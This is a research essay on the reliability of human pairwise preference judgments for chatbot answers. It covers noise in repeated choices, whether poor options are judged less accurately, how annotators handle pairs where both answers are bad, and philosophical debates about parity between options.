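A match rate of 68 percent does not mean that each answer is only 68 percent reliable, because either of the two answers can be the odd one out. If a person gives their usual answer with probability p on each occasion, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68 percent then corresponds to a p of 80 percent. The same sum gives 85 percent for the strong preferences and 71 percent for the slight ones. (It treats every change as a reversal. The scale also offered "about the same", so some people may only have retreated to a tie.)

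The sample is small. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in six.

Repeated ratings of single items are also unstable. In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more out of 100 in 19.9 percent of these pairs. In a second dataset, they looked at four pairs of prompts in which they judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9 percent), a person rated the less harmful prompt as worse by more than 15 points. People who saw both prompts side by side would probably make this mistake less often.

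People may also fail to recognize which answer they chose a moment ago. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91 percent of the 200 cases. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

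This doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong, because the page showed only one answer and participants had to remember which text they had picked. People may be most likely to miss a swap when the two options are close. Wu found that pattern in AI judges, which accepted a false report of their choice more often when their preference had been weak.

### Does the error rate reach 50 percent?

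No experiment can measure accuracy at a gap of zero, because neither option is the right answer. Any group of "closest pairs" also includes some with a real difference. Experiments can at most show accuracy approaching 50 percent as the gap shrinks, and the 62 percent estimate for the closest robot postures is consistent with that.

The estimate could be too low, because it assumes that people who can't decide would guess at random. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge directly compared pairs of answers that it had scored equally when rating them separately. It picked the better answer 78.5 percent of the time, ranging from 66.3 percent for small gaps to 94.1 percent for large ones. People who answer "Can't decide" might also do better than chance if they had to choose, though the AI result can't establish that.

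The repeat judgments about stored facts allow a stricter test of the theory. Suppose the true gaps follow a bell curve, and each day's impression adds fresh noise of the kind Thurstone described, with just enough noise that 68 percent of answers repeat. If people say "much better" for the 46 strongest impressions on the first day and "slightly better" for the other 29, the theory predicts that they will repeat 75 percent of the strong preferences and 56 percent of the slight ones. They actually repeated 74 and 59 percent.

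With only 75 judgments, the close fit could be luck. But the theory offers a simple reason why people abandoned a quarter of the preferences they had called strong. A preference can feel strong partly because that day's noise added to the true gap between the options.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which would make them wrong at least 5 percent of the time even when the gap between options is wide. Mistake rates in the robot experiments were lower. The people who judged the drawer attempts were wrong on only 2.4 percent of the pairs they decided, and Kadokawa and colleagues' participants made no mistakes above a gap of 0.3. However, a true mistake rate of 2 percent would still produce 100 correct answers in a row about one time in eight.

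Those judges could leave a pair undecided, and the posture task had a simple criterion and an on-screen reference video. Contractors who answer every few seconds for hours will probably make mistakes more often. The 10 percent assumption could be too high for some judges and too low for others. A designer can check it by including some pairs with an obvious answer.

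## Whether choices between poor options are less accurate

Suppose a judge compares two chatbot answers worth 1 and 2 on a ten-point scale, and then two worth 8 and 9. The gap is 1 in both pairs, but the overall value (the sum of the two options' values) is 3 for the first pair and 17 for the second. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts 73 percent accuracy for both pairs. If people do worse on the first pair, poor quality must itself cause mistakes.

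Psychologists and economists have studied choices between poor options using snacks, gambles and patches of light, but hardly ever using anything as bad as a failed chatbot answer. They mostly agree that people take longer to choose between poor options than between good ones that differ in value by the same amount, but they disagree about whether those choices are less accurate.

### What the theories predict

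An old idea implies that poor options are easier to tell apart than good ones. The difference between $1 and $2 feels larger than the difference between $11 and $12, and the same may be true of value in general. If felt value grows with the logarithm of true value, answers worth 1 and 2 feel 0.69 apart, while answers worth 8 and 9 feel 0.12 apart. A judge whose choices follow the logistic curve would then pick the better answer 67 percent of the time in the poor pair and 53 percent of the time in the good pair.

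This idea wrongly predicts quicker choices between poor options. Three other explanations correctly predict slower ones. People may process high values better, perhaps because large rewards make them more engaged. They may take less care when both options are good, since either would do. Or the noise in their impressions may grow with the values. In the drift-diffusion model, larger fluctuations make the running total of evidence reach a bound sooner, and make it more likely to reach the wrong one.

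| Explanation | Speed on poor pairs, compared with good pairs | Accuracy on poor pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gap matters | Same | Same |
| Sensitivity falls as value rises | Faster | Higher |
| People process high values better | Slower | Lower |
| People take less care over good options | Slower | Higher |
| Noise grows with value | Slower | Higher |

Only better processing of high values would make people worse at judging poor pairs.

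Steverson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure of time*, worked out when it makes sense to take less care. They compare a choice between options worth 15 and 20 with one between options worth 10,015 and 10,020. Picking the better option gains 5 either way. If each second of delay subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, both choices deserve the same amount of thought. But if each second takes 1 percent off the value of the chosen option, the person loses about 0.2 per second in the first choice and about 100 in the second, so they should make the second choice almost at once. The proof assumes that all values are positive. If both outcomes were harmful, delay would shrink the harm, and the same reasoning would favour putting the decision off.

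In one experiment, 80 people chose repeatedly between lotteries that paid $20, $5 or a snack. In half of the blocks, every lottery had a chance of paying $20 that was 20 percentage points higher and a chance of paying $5 that was 20 points lower. This raised the expected value of both options by $3 and left the gap between them unchanged. Average decision time fell from 3.96 to 3.71 seconds. People's choices were no more or less consistent, and they picked the lottery with the higher expected utility about as often. Each choice came up only four times per block, so the experiment could have missed a small change in consistency.

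The extra $3 sped people up about as much as widening the gap by $1.08 would have. A program that treats slow answers as a sign of a near-tie could therefore underestimate the gap between two poor options.

### Snacks, abstract art and coloured squares

The best-known evidence that people judge high-value options more accurately comes from *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports three experiments, each with 270 choices per person. In the first, 44 people rated snacks from 0 to 10 and then chose between snacks from the same third of the scale. In the second, 50 people did the same with abstract pictures. A choice counted as accurate if the person picked the item they had rated higher.

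Ratings are noisy, and may be noisier at one end of the scale than the other. The third experiment avoided this problem by using objective values. Seventy people learned that 12 colours were worth 1 to 12 points, and then chose between groups of six coloured squares. The researchers made low-value and high-value versions of each choice by subtracting or adding 4 points per square. The low-value version of one choice was between groups worth 9 and 18 points in total, and the high-value version was between groups worth 57 and 66.

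In all three experiments, people decided faster as the overall value of the options rose. Their accuracy also rose with overall value for pictures (p = 0.001) and colours (p = 0.004), but not significantly for snacks (p = 0.38).

Most of the improvement in accuracy came at the top of the value scale. With snacks and pictures, people were significantly more accurate on high-value choices than on middling ones, but no less accurate on low-value choices than on middling ones. Only the colour experiment found a significant drop in accuracy from middling to low-value choices (p = 0.026). That is the relevant comparison for poor options, and it gives much weaker support than the paper's title suggests.

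The experiments also tested whether people take less care over good options. Before some blocks, a message told people whether low, middling or high values were coming. People chose more slowly after a message about high values than after one about middling values, although the effect was clearly significant only with pictures. If people took less care over good options, the message about high values should have made them even faster. In the picture experiment, people were also less accurate after a message about low values than after one about middling values. This fits the idea that people don't try as hard when they expect nothing good, but the other two experiments did not clearly confirm it.

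Pirrone and Tsetsos suggested that high values had made people more motivated, not more sensitive to differences, and that grouping choices by value had encouraged this. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin, Smith and colleagues repeated the colour task with 52 people and mixed the values in every block. People were again faster and more accurate at higher values (p = 0.027 for accuracy). The result doesn't show whether motivation or sensitivity was responsible, but a designer who only wants to know how often judges make mistakes doesn't need to know the cause.

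### Forty datasets together

In *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025) then reanalysed 40 datasets in which people chose between two options at their own pace, including the experiments by Shevlin and colleagues. Twelve of the datasets came from studies that were not designed to examine overall value, which reduces the risk that only striking results were published. For each dataset, they estimated how response time and accuracy changed with overall value while holding the gap between the options constant, and then pooled the estimates.

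Response times fell reliably as overall value rose (b = −0.035, p < 0.001). The pooled effect on accuracy was small and not significant (b = −0.038, p = 0.146). The table shows what these estimates imply for poorer pairs (one standard deviation below average in overall value), assuming people are right 75 percent of the time at average value.

| Kind of choice | Datasets | Extra time on poorer pairs | Accuracy on poorer pairs |
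|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, mostly between foods | 21 | 4.7% | 74.5% |
| Abstract symbols with learned values | 5 | 4.8% | 74.7% |
| Numbers and gambles | 7 | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| Which patch is brighter | 7 | 2.4% | 79.5% |
| All | 40 | 3.6% | 75.7% |

Only the brightness tasks show a clear effect on accuracy. People do better on the dimmer pairs in these tasks, although one of the seven datasets showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Noise that grows with brightness could explain the result, as could stronger competition between the two responses. The result is hard to apply to chatbot answers, because being dim doesn't make a patch of light a poor option.

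An average near zero can include real effects in both directions. Of the 21 preference datasets, five showed significantly higher accuracy at high value and two showed significantly lower accuracy. Shevlin and colleagues had themselves run a gambling task in which high-value choices were less accurate, although there is no objective standard for the right choice between two gambles. The datasets differed so much that accuracy on the poorer pairs in a new, similar task could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 81 percent. People therefore don't misjudge poor options as a general rule, but overall value may still reduce accuracy in a particular task.

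The response times also suggest that better processing is not the whole explanation. People chose faster between two equally valuable options when both were worth more. Greater sensitivity to differences in value should not have sped up these choices, because there was no difference to detect.

### A model that allows either result

Pirrone and colleagues suggest that a model called the leaky competing accumulator could produce all of these patterns. This model keeps a separate running total of evidence for each option, whereas the drift-diffusion model keeps a single total. The more valuable an option is, the faster its total climbs. The totals leak, so old evidence gradually fades, and each total also pushes the other down. The person chooses the option whose total reaches a threshold first.

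High values raise both totals quickly, so decisions are fast. The simulations raised both values while keeping the gap between them fixed, and in most of them accuracy fell as the values rose. But accuracy could rise when the threshold fell over time and the model included both leakage and competition. A plausible reason is that two weak options never build up large totals, so the threshold drops to their level while chance still strongly affects which total is larger.

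Pirrone and colleagues call these simulations preliminary. In the model, faster choices can be either more or less accurate. It doesn't yet predict which will happen in a given task, so a designer can't use it to work out whether judges comparing failed answers will be more or less accurate.

### Asking which option is worst

In nearly all of these studies, people were asked to pick the option they liked more, so the more valuable an option was, the better it matched the question. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated value from this match by changing the question. In two studies of 30 people each, participants saw sets of four consumer goods and picked the best item in some blocks and the worst in others.

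When people had to pick the best item, they were faster with more valuable sets, as usual. When they had to pick the worst, they were faster with less valuable sets. The two effects were almost equal in size, and people were about equally fast at both tasks overall. The reversal also appeared in a follow-up with real products at stake and in another where people only chose the worst item.

Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, found something similar by tracking eye movements. People looked longer at the better of two snacks when choosing which they would like to eat, and longer at the worse one when choosing which they would rather avoid.

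People are slow to choose between poor options because they are looking for something good and there is little of it to find, not simply because the options are poor. A judge asked which of two failed answers is better is in the same position, and might answer sooner if asked which is worse.

Changing the wording of the question could save time and perhaps spare judges some frustration, but it might not make their choices more accurate. In the studies with consumer goods, overall value did not significantly affect how consistently people chose the right item under either question. Whether the change would reduce mistakes on failed answers is unknown.

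### When both options are losses

The least attractive snacks in the experiments by Shevlin and colleagues were neutral rather than bad. A rating of 0 meant that the person neither liked nor disliked the snack, and people could remove a snack from the later choices by pressing a button marked "Would Not Eat". The picture experiment had a similar button. Shevlin and colleagues mostly did not find a drop in accuracy at the bottom of the scale, but they point out that unpleasant options might have produced one.

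Experiments with losses come closer to testing this. *Decomposing the effects of context valence and feedback information* (Fontanesi, Palminteri and Lebreton, 2019) combined four experiments in which a total of 89 people learned by trial and error which of two symbols to choose. In a winning pair, one symbol won a point 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. In a losing pair, one symbol lost a point 25 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. The better symbol was worth half a point more on average in both kinds of pair, but in a losing pair, choosing it only meant losing less often.

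People were slower with the losing pairs but about equally accurate. Fontanesi and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model and found that people spent longer on steps other than weighing the evidence, such as taking in the symbols and pressing the key, when facing losses. They explain the equal accuracy with a learning model in which people judge each result against what they have come to expect from that pair, so that losing nothing in a losing pair begins to count as a success.

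A judge who reads many failed answers might similarly come to treat the less harmful failure as the good answer. But the people in these experiments learned from the result of every choice, while judges of chatbot answers often get no feedback.

Results are similar for gambles that people can assess without learning. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* (2015), 104 people took an average of 2.79 seconds to decide about possible losses and 1.90 seconds about possible gains. Differences in expected value explained slightly more of the variation in their choices over losses (38 percent) than over gains (34 percent). *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* (2021) provides some contrary evidence, as people were slower with losses and their choices suggested that they found losses harder.

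*Can Sophie's Choice Be Adequately Captured by Cold Computation of Minimizing Losses?* (2011) asked people which of two things they would rather lose. They took longest and reported the most difficulty when both things were vital to them, and chose more quickly and easily when both were trivial. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment doesn't show whether people choose less accurately between terrible options.

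### How precisely experts mark weak performances

Sports judges regularly score poor performances, under detailed rules and with real consequences. *Judging the Judges: Evaluating the Performance of International Gymnastics Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) analysed 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances in artistic gymnastics. It took the panel's median mark for each performance as the best available estimate of its quality and measured how far each judge's mark differed from that median. The marks varied more as the performances got worse, except for the few routines that gymnasts abandoned or completely botched.

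Gymnastics has too few complete failures to show how much judges disagree at the very bottom of the scale. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges: A General Framework for Evaluating the Performance of International Sports Judges*, therefore examined eight sports, including diving and snowboarding, where failures are common. In those two sports, the judges agreed closely about outstanding and atrocious performances and disagreed most about mediocre ones. Heiniger and Mercier explain that an outstanding performance has few errors to deduct and an atrocious one has few components left to score, while a mediocre one has many of both.

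Dressage was the exception. Its judges disagreed more as the riding approached perfection, apparently because they had no shared idea of excellent riding. Good work can therefore also be hard to judge if the standard is vague.

If chatbot answers are like gymnastics routines, a long answer with a dozen errors will be harder to judge than a nearly perfect one. Under Thurstone's formula, noisier marks produce more wrong comparisons for the same difference in quality. The gymnastics evidence is the best evidence that poor quality itself causes mistakes, though it applies to flawed work that is mostly complete, not to total failures.

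Close agreement about total failures may be less useful than it looks. If every judge gives two failed dives a 0, the panel agrees perfectly, but the scores don't show which dive was better. Mercier and Heiniger make a similar point about the vault, where judges are unusually accurate but gymnasts are still hard to rank because many perform the same jump about equally well. Some agreement at either end of the scale is also forced, because judges can't mark below the minimum or above the maximum. And comparing judges with the panel's median can't detect errors that most judges share.

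### From snacks to failed answers

The choice experiments are good evidence against a universal rule, but they leave out much of what makes a failed answer hard to judge. Snacks and coloured squares have no faults to count, and people can usually tell how much they want a crisp or a chocolate bar by looking at it. A judge comparing two programs that both crash may have to find the fault in each and work out how much repair it needs. This takes more effort when there are more faults, as it does for a panel marking a messy routine.

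The snack and picture experiments also defined mistakes differently. They counted a choice as accurate if it matched the person's own earlier ratings, so nobody could be wrong because they lacked knowledge. But someone judging two false medical answers can be consistent and still pick the more dangerous one if they don't know the medicine, even if it is much more dangerous than the other.

Incentives may also matter. People choosing between snacks may have to eat the one they pick, so they have a reason to choose carefully even when neither is appealing. A paid judge doesn't have to use either answer and may see little point in ranking two that nobody should use.

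Researchers could test whether people judge failed answers less accurately by keeping the gap in quality the same for poor and good pairs, as in the experiment with coloured squares. For example, the two programs in a poor pair might pass 1 and 3 of 10 equally important tests, and those in a good pair might pass 7 and 9. Judges would choose the better program in each pair without seeing the test results. If they were less accurate on the poor pair, the size of the gap could not be the reason.

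## What annotators do when both answers are bad

Annotators regularly see pairs in which both chatbot answers are bad. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three new annotators rejudge 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset from 2022. Half of the pairs came from the dataset's helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part. The new annotators could agree or disagree with the original annotator's choice, or answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they wrote down their reasons.

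By majority vote, the three annotators called both answers bad in 25 percent of the pairs and reversed the original choice in another 25 percent. All three disagreed with one another in fewer than 5 percent. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the four possible answers had been equally common, this would mean that any two annotators agreed about 60 percent of the time.

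The sample had only 160 pairs, so the true share of both-bad pairs in the dataset could be from about 19 to 32 percent. The annotators belonged to the same laboratory as Yeh and colleagues and knew the dataset well, so they probably noticed more faults than a contractor would and may have expected to find bad labels.

The 25 percent is not a mistake rate. Annotators who answered "both are bad" didn't say which answer was worse, so the study can't show how often the original judges chose wrongly on those pairs. The judges could have picked the less bad answer every time.

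### What was wrong with the answers

Yeh and colleagues sorted the both-bad pairs by the main source of trouble. In 39 percent, both answers made harmful suggestions. In 36 percent, both contained misinformation or missed the point of the question. In the other 25 percent, people could judge the answers by different criteria. These are shares of about 40 pairs, so the difference between 39 and 36 percent is not meaningful. Harmful answers are probably more common in this sample than in ordinary use, because half of it came from the harmlessness data.

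In one of the harmful pairs, a user has asked how to rob a neighbour's house, received some tips, and now wants to know whether to go late at night. The original judge chose the answer that discusses when the neighbours are likely to be out or off their guard, then advises against stealing laptops and cameras because that could endanger the user's livelihood. The rejected answer warns that the user would have to be very quiet and probably couldn't manage it, but calls the idea "worth a try".

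Yeh and colleagues argue that nothing could justify calling one such answer less harmful than the other, so a judge with no "both are bad" option has to pick at random. That claim seems too strong for this pair. The chosen answer gives a burglar more practical help, while the rejected one gives more encouragement. A judge could defend either choice by arguing that one of those matters more.

### Are they hidden near-ties?

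The simplest explanation for annotators' mistakes when both answers are bad is that scores bunch at the bottom of the scale, so the answers are nearly tied, much as two failed dives both get a 0.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed over time. About 17 percent of the votes were "both are bad" and 19 percent were ties.

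Visitors became harder to please. During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same two models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. These extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed level. Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold. A visitor rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of it, and the threshold rose as people got used to better chatbots. (People may also have read more critically, which would look the same in the votes.)

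So by August, visitors were rejecting both answers in many pairs where they would have named a winner in January. The share of votes that named a winner fell by about 14 points over the period, from roughly 71 to 56 percent. If the lost votes had been guesses made at random, the stronger model's share of the remaining wins would have risen from about 67 to 71 percent. It stayed at about 67 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Visitors had apparently been choosing between those answers about as well as between any others.

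This arithmetic is rough because the stronger model doesn't always give the better answer, and a decline in visitors' ability to tell answers apart could have hidden the trace. The votes that disappeared also concern the mildest failures, which fell just short of a rising threshold. Answers that everyone would have rejected from the start may still be close to tied.

Rising standards may also have inflated the count in the relabelling study. The new annotators were judging chatbots from 2022 and had since seen better ones. In another pair from the dataset, a user who has just moved to a new city asks how to meet people. One answer offers to connect the user with a service that can help, and the other rambles about sociological research on how people make friends and find jobs. Yeh and colleagues point out that a demanding annotator would call both useless, while a lenient one would find the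 first slightly better. The two annotators may agree about which answer is better and differ only on how good an answer has to be.

### Flaws that nobody has ranked

Two bad answers can also differ widely in quality and be bad in different ways. One user in the dataset wants a program to read books aloud, most of them in epub format. The answer the original judge chose asks about the user's budget and preferred format, although the user has just given the format. The rejected answer names two products and then breaks off mid-sentence.

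Yeh and colleagues treat this as a choice between a careful answer and a quick one, but each answer also has an obvious fault, since one ignores what the user said and the other stops halfway. The annotators had no ranking of which faults were worse because the study let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless. They noted the same kind of conflict in other pairs, such as a choice between an incomplete answer and one with false information.

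Two annotators comparing the same pair of bad answers may hold firm but opposite preferences, each making the same choice every time. A reward model trained on their pooled choices would score the two answers as nearly tied.

Differing criteria also accounted for 29 percent of the pairs on which the annotators agreed least, about the same share as among the both-bad pairs, so this problem is not limited to bad answers. But written guidelines tend to describe good answers, so they are little help to an annotator who finds nothing good in either answer.

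### Judges who stop reading

People don't always finish reading the answers they compare. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people judged 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except where a participant pointed the mouse, so the software could record which words they read.

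Participants mostly skipped words near the end of an answer. The answers averaged 130 to 140 words, and participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the one they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the weaker answer early and see no reason to finish it. People could also be rejecting an answer partly because they never reached its best part.

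If one answer is good and the other is bad, an annotator who stops reading the bad one saves time and does little harm. If both are bad, the same habit could lead the annotator to stop reading both and compare only their openings. An answer that starts badly and recovers would then lose to one that starts well and ends in nonsense. An annotator who stops at the first serious error would also miss that one answer contains one error and the other six.

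That is an extrapolation, because de Langis and colleagues did not separate out the pairs in which both answers were bad. Some of their other results don't fit it well. Participants who disagreed with each other read 57 percent of the words, and those who agreed read 58 percent, so skipping was not linked to disagreement, although two people who both miss the ending can still agree. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly and went back and forth between the answers more often. People facing a hard choice may therefore read more, much as people in the laboratory take longer over poor options.

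### When an irrelevant detail decides

Some prompts have no good answer. Yeh and colleagues found one that asked the chatbot to guess the colour of the user's eyes. One guess is as good as another, so a judge who has to choose between two must do so for some other reason. Yeh and colleagues suggest that when answers are misleading or irrelevant, judges fall back on unimportant details. This is plausible given the long line of psychological research, described by Ghafouri and colleagues, showing that people without a settled preference often form one on the spot from whatever stands out at the time.

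Guidelines can have the same effect by accident. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had to put correctness first, and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were otherwise tied. This works well when both answers are correct, but when they are equally wrong, the choice depends on qualities such as fluency. Those annotators could answer "both bad / cannot judge" instead, but in a forced choice the more fluent wrong answer would win.

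One participant in the reading study compared two answers to a question about flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other went off topic and listed uses of mayonnaise, including as a weapon. The participant lingered over the remark about the weapon and chose that answer. A single case proves nothing, and the participant may have just been amused.

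Mistakes will look random if judges base their choice on a different detail each time, but repeatedly relying on the same detail, such as length, creates a systematic bias. This bias is strongest when the content gives them no basis for choosing. There is little direct evidence of either pattern in people. Yeh and colleagues drew their inference from reading the pairs, without watching or questioning the original judges.

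### Telling the explanations apart

Repeated judgments could help to separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Same judge asked again | Several judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden near-tie | Often switches | Often disagree |
| Flaws that nobody has ranked | Usually repeats the choice | Often disagree |
| Judges stop reading | Repeats the choice unless they read further | Agree if one opening is clearly better |
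| An irrelevant detail decides | Repeats the choice if the same detail stands out | Agree if it stands out to everyone |

The last two rows are the more worrying ones, since judges could agree with each other and still be wrong.

None of these studies asked the same people to compare the same failed answers twice. Datasets with several judgments per pair could at least show how far judges disagree, but their makers often remove the pairs in which both answers failed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, and discarded any pair that even one annotator had marked "Neither response is valid".

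### People call a tie and a model picks a winner

AI models seem more willing than human annotators to choose between two failed answers. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare worked solutions to maths problems. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference verdicts. Three graduate students judged 100 of the same pairs to check its verdicts. In 25 of these pairs, both solutions were wrong or unfinished.

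The students and the model chose from the same four verdicts: A is better, B is better, equally good or equally bad.

| Verdict | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution is better | 47 | 59 | 52 | 60 |
| Equally good | 23 | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| Equally bad | 30 | 18 | 30 | 20 |

When both solutions failed, the model tended to pick the "less wrong" one, whereas the students called them equally bad. This difference was one of degree, since the second student's totals were similar to the model's.

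At least part of the difference comes from the instructions. Li and colleagues told the students to answer "equally bad" when both solutions failed. The model's prompt listed the same four criteria (correctness, logical soundness, clarity and efficiency) but did not include that rule. The students may have seen which solution was less wrong and still answered "equally bad" because they were told to.

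An earlier comparison has a similar weakness. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, studied 5,103 comparisons of chatbots that search the web. Users called both answers bad in 11.4 percent of them and called a tie in another 20.5 percent. GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time, called a tie in only 4.25 percent. It therefore named a winner in at least 63 percent of the pairs that users called both bad, even if all of its ties were among those pairs. But its prompt had no "both bad" option and described a tie as two answers with the same sources and nearly identical information, so two answers that were wrong in different ways would not have counted as a tie.

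The students were right to call two failed solutions equally bad if the question is whether anyone should rely on either. But the model was right to pick one if the question is which contains better reasoning, since "equally bad" is then wrong whenever the reasoning differs.

But the model did not always choose for a good reason. When two solutions had errors of similar severity, it favoured the one whose final number was closer to the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 100. One solution reaches 98 through a nonsensical argument, and the other is correct until the last line, where it drops a zero and reaches 10. The first is closer to the right number, but the second is better mathematics. Li and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The objection assumes that failed solutions can be ranked, which their instructions told the students not to do.

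### Two wrong proofs

A pair of proofs shows how "which is better?" can have a correct answer when neither option is acceptable. Two students have to prove that squaring an odd number and subtracting 1 always gives a multiple of 8. (For 5, the result is 24.)

Student A writes the odd number as 2k + 1 and its square as 4k² + 2k + 1. The student then subtracts 1 and gets 4k(k + 1). Either k or k + 1 must be even, so the result is a multiple of 8. The square should have been 4k² + 4k + 1. As written, the proof is invalid because the second step doesn't follow from the first, but changing 2k to 4k in the square repairs it.

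Student B begins by stating that every odd number above 3 is prime, which is false because 9 is not prime. The remaining steps are correct. Every prime above 3 is one more or one less than a multiple of 6, and squaring any such number and subtracting 1 gives a multiple of 24, which is also a multiple of 8. If the proof were sound, 9² − 1 would be a multiple of 24, but it is 80. To repair the proof, the student would need a new argument for 9, 15, 21 and every other odd multiple of 3.

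Neither proof is valid, so an examiner who only accepts valid proofs must fail both. But A's is clearly better, because it contains the right idea and needs one correction, while B's leaves out a third of all odd numbers. If a judge feels this difference as a gap of 3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, they will pick A's proof 95 percent of the time. A judge who thinks only in terms of pass and fail will feel no gap and will guess if forced to choose.

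The other explanations also apply to this pair. A judge who stops reading at the first error will find one early in each proof and never see that the rest of A's proof is sound. A judge who can't follow the algebra may prefer B's proof because it reads more smoothly.

The ranking also depends on what "better" means for the task. An almost correct proof is better than one that is far off because someone can fix it, but when the question is how to commit a burglary, the almost correct answer is the worse one because someone can use it. If the guidelines only ask for the better answer, annotators have to work out what "better" means on every pair.

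## Indifference, conflict and having no preference

In a forced choice, a judge who can't decide between two answers still has to pick "A" or "B", and that pick looks the same in the data as a real preference. The judge could be in any of four states. To see how they differ, suppose someone corrects a spelling mistake in answer A and asks the judge again.

| State of the judge | Example | After the correction to A |
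|---|---|---|
| The options are equal | Two answers give the same bus times in different words | Picks A |
| The reasons conflict | One answer is accurate but blunt, the other kind but incomplete | Usually still can't choose |
| Neither option is good enough | Both answers contain a program that crashes | Still rejects both |
| The judge has no view | Both answers are proofs that the judge can't follow | May pick A because of its spelling |

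A person may have no preference because they don't know enough to judge, or because neither option is better, as with two stock greetings. A person who rejects both options may still rank one above the other, as with the two proofs about odd numbers.

### The small-improvement test

The spelling correction is a version of a test philosophers use to check whether two options are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, a small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it better than the musical one. Most people judge that it wouldn't, so the two careers were not equal. Luce published an early version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

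A reward model cannot reproduce this pattern. If it scores A and B equally and the improved A higher than A, it must also score the improved A higher than B.

The test rules out exact equality, but it doesn't prove that the judge's reasons conflict. A judge with the kind of threshold Luce described can give the same answers. Suppose the judge only notices differences larger than 1, and A is worth 0, B is worth 0.6 and the improved A is worth 1.2. The judge notices that the improved A is better than the original, but can't tell whether either version is better or worse than B.

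Larger improvements can distinguish the two cases. If the judge's only problem is a threshold of 1, any improvement to A of more than 2 will lead them to choose A. A judge torn between accuracy and kindness may need a much larger improvement. A researcher could therefore improve A in steps and record how much it takes for the judge to choose it.

The test is least reliable for a judge with no view. Someone who can't follow either proof may choose whichever has better spelling, which makes the proofs look equal even if one is sound and the other is nonsense.

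### Better, worse, equal or on a par?

If one career is neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, it may seem that nobody can compare them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo:

1. Neither artist is more creative than the other.
2. A slightly more creative Michelangelo would still not be more creative than Mozart, so the two are not equally creative.
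3. Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable.
4. A long series of sculptors leads from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the last in a single respect.
5. Such a small difference can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before.
6. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
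7. Since they are comparable but none of the three usual relations holds, there must be a fourth.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. It resembles the argument that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so even a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable" is vague in the same way as "heap", and that Chang's argument illicitly relies on this vagueness.

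Other critics dispute the second step. "Better" may be vague, as "bald" is, and some pairs may be borderline cases. On this view, one of the three usual relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) defends a version of this reply, arguing that the test can't distinguish incomparable options from ones whose ranking is indeterminate. Chang answers that vagueness doesn't explain the hard cases.

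A simpler reply is that one career is better or the two are equally good, but nobody knows which. If so, someone who knew enough about both careers could rank them.

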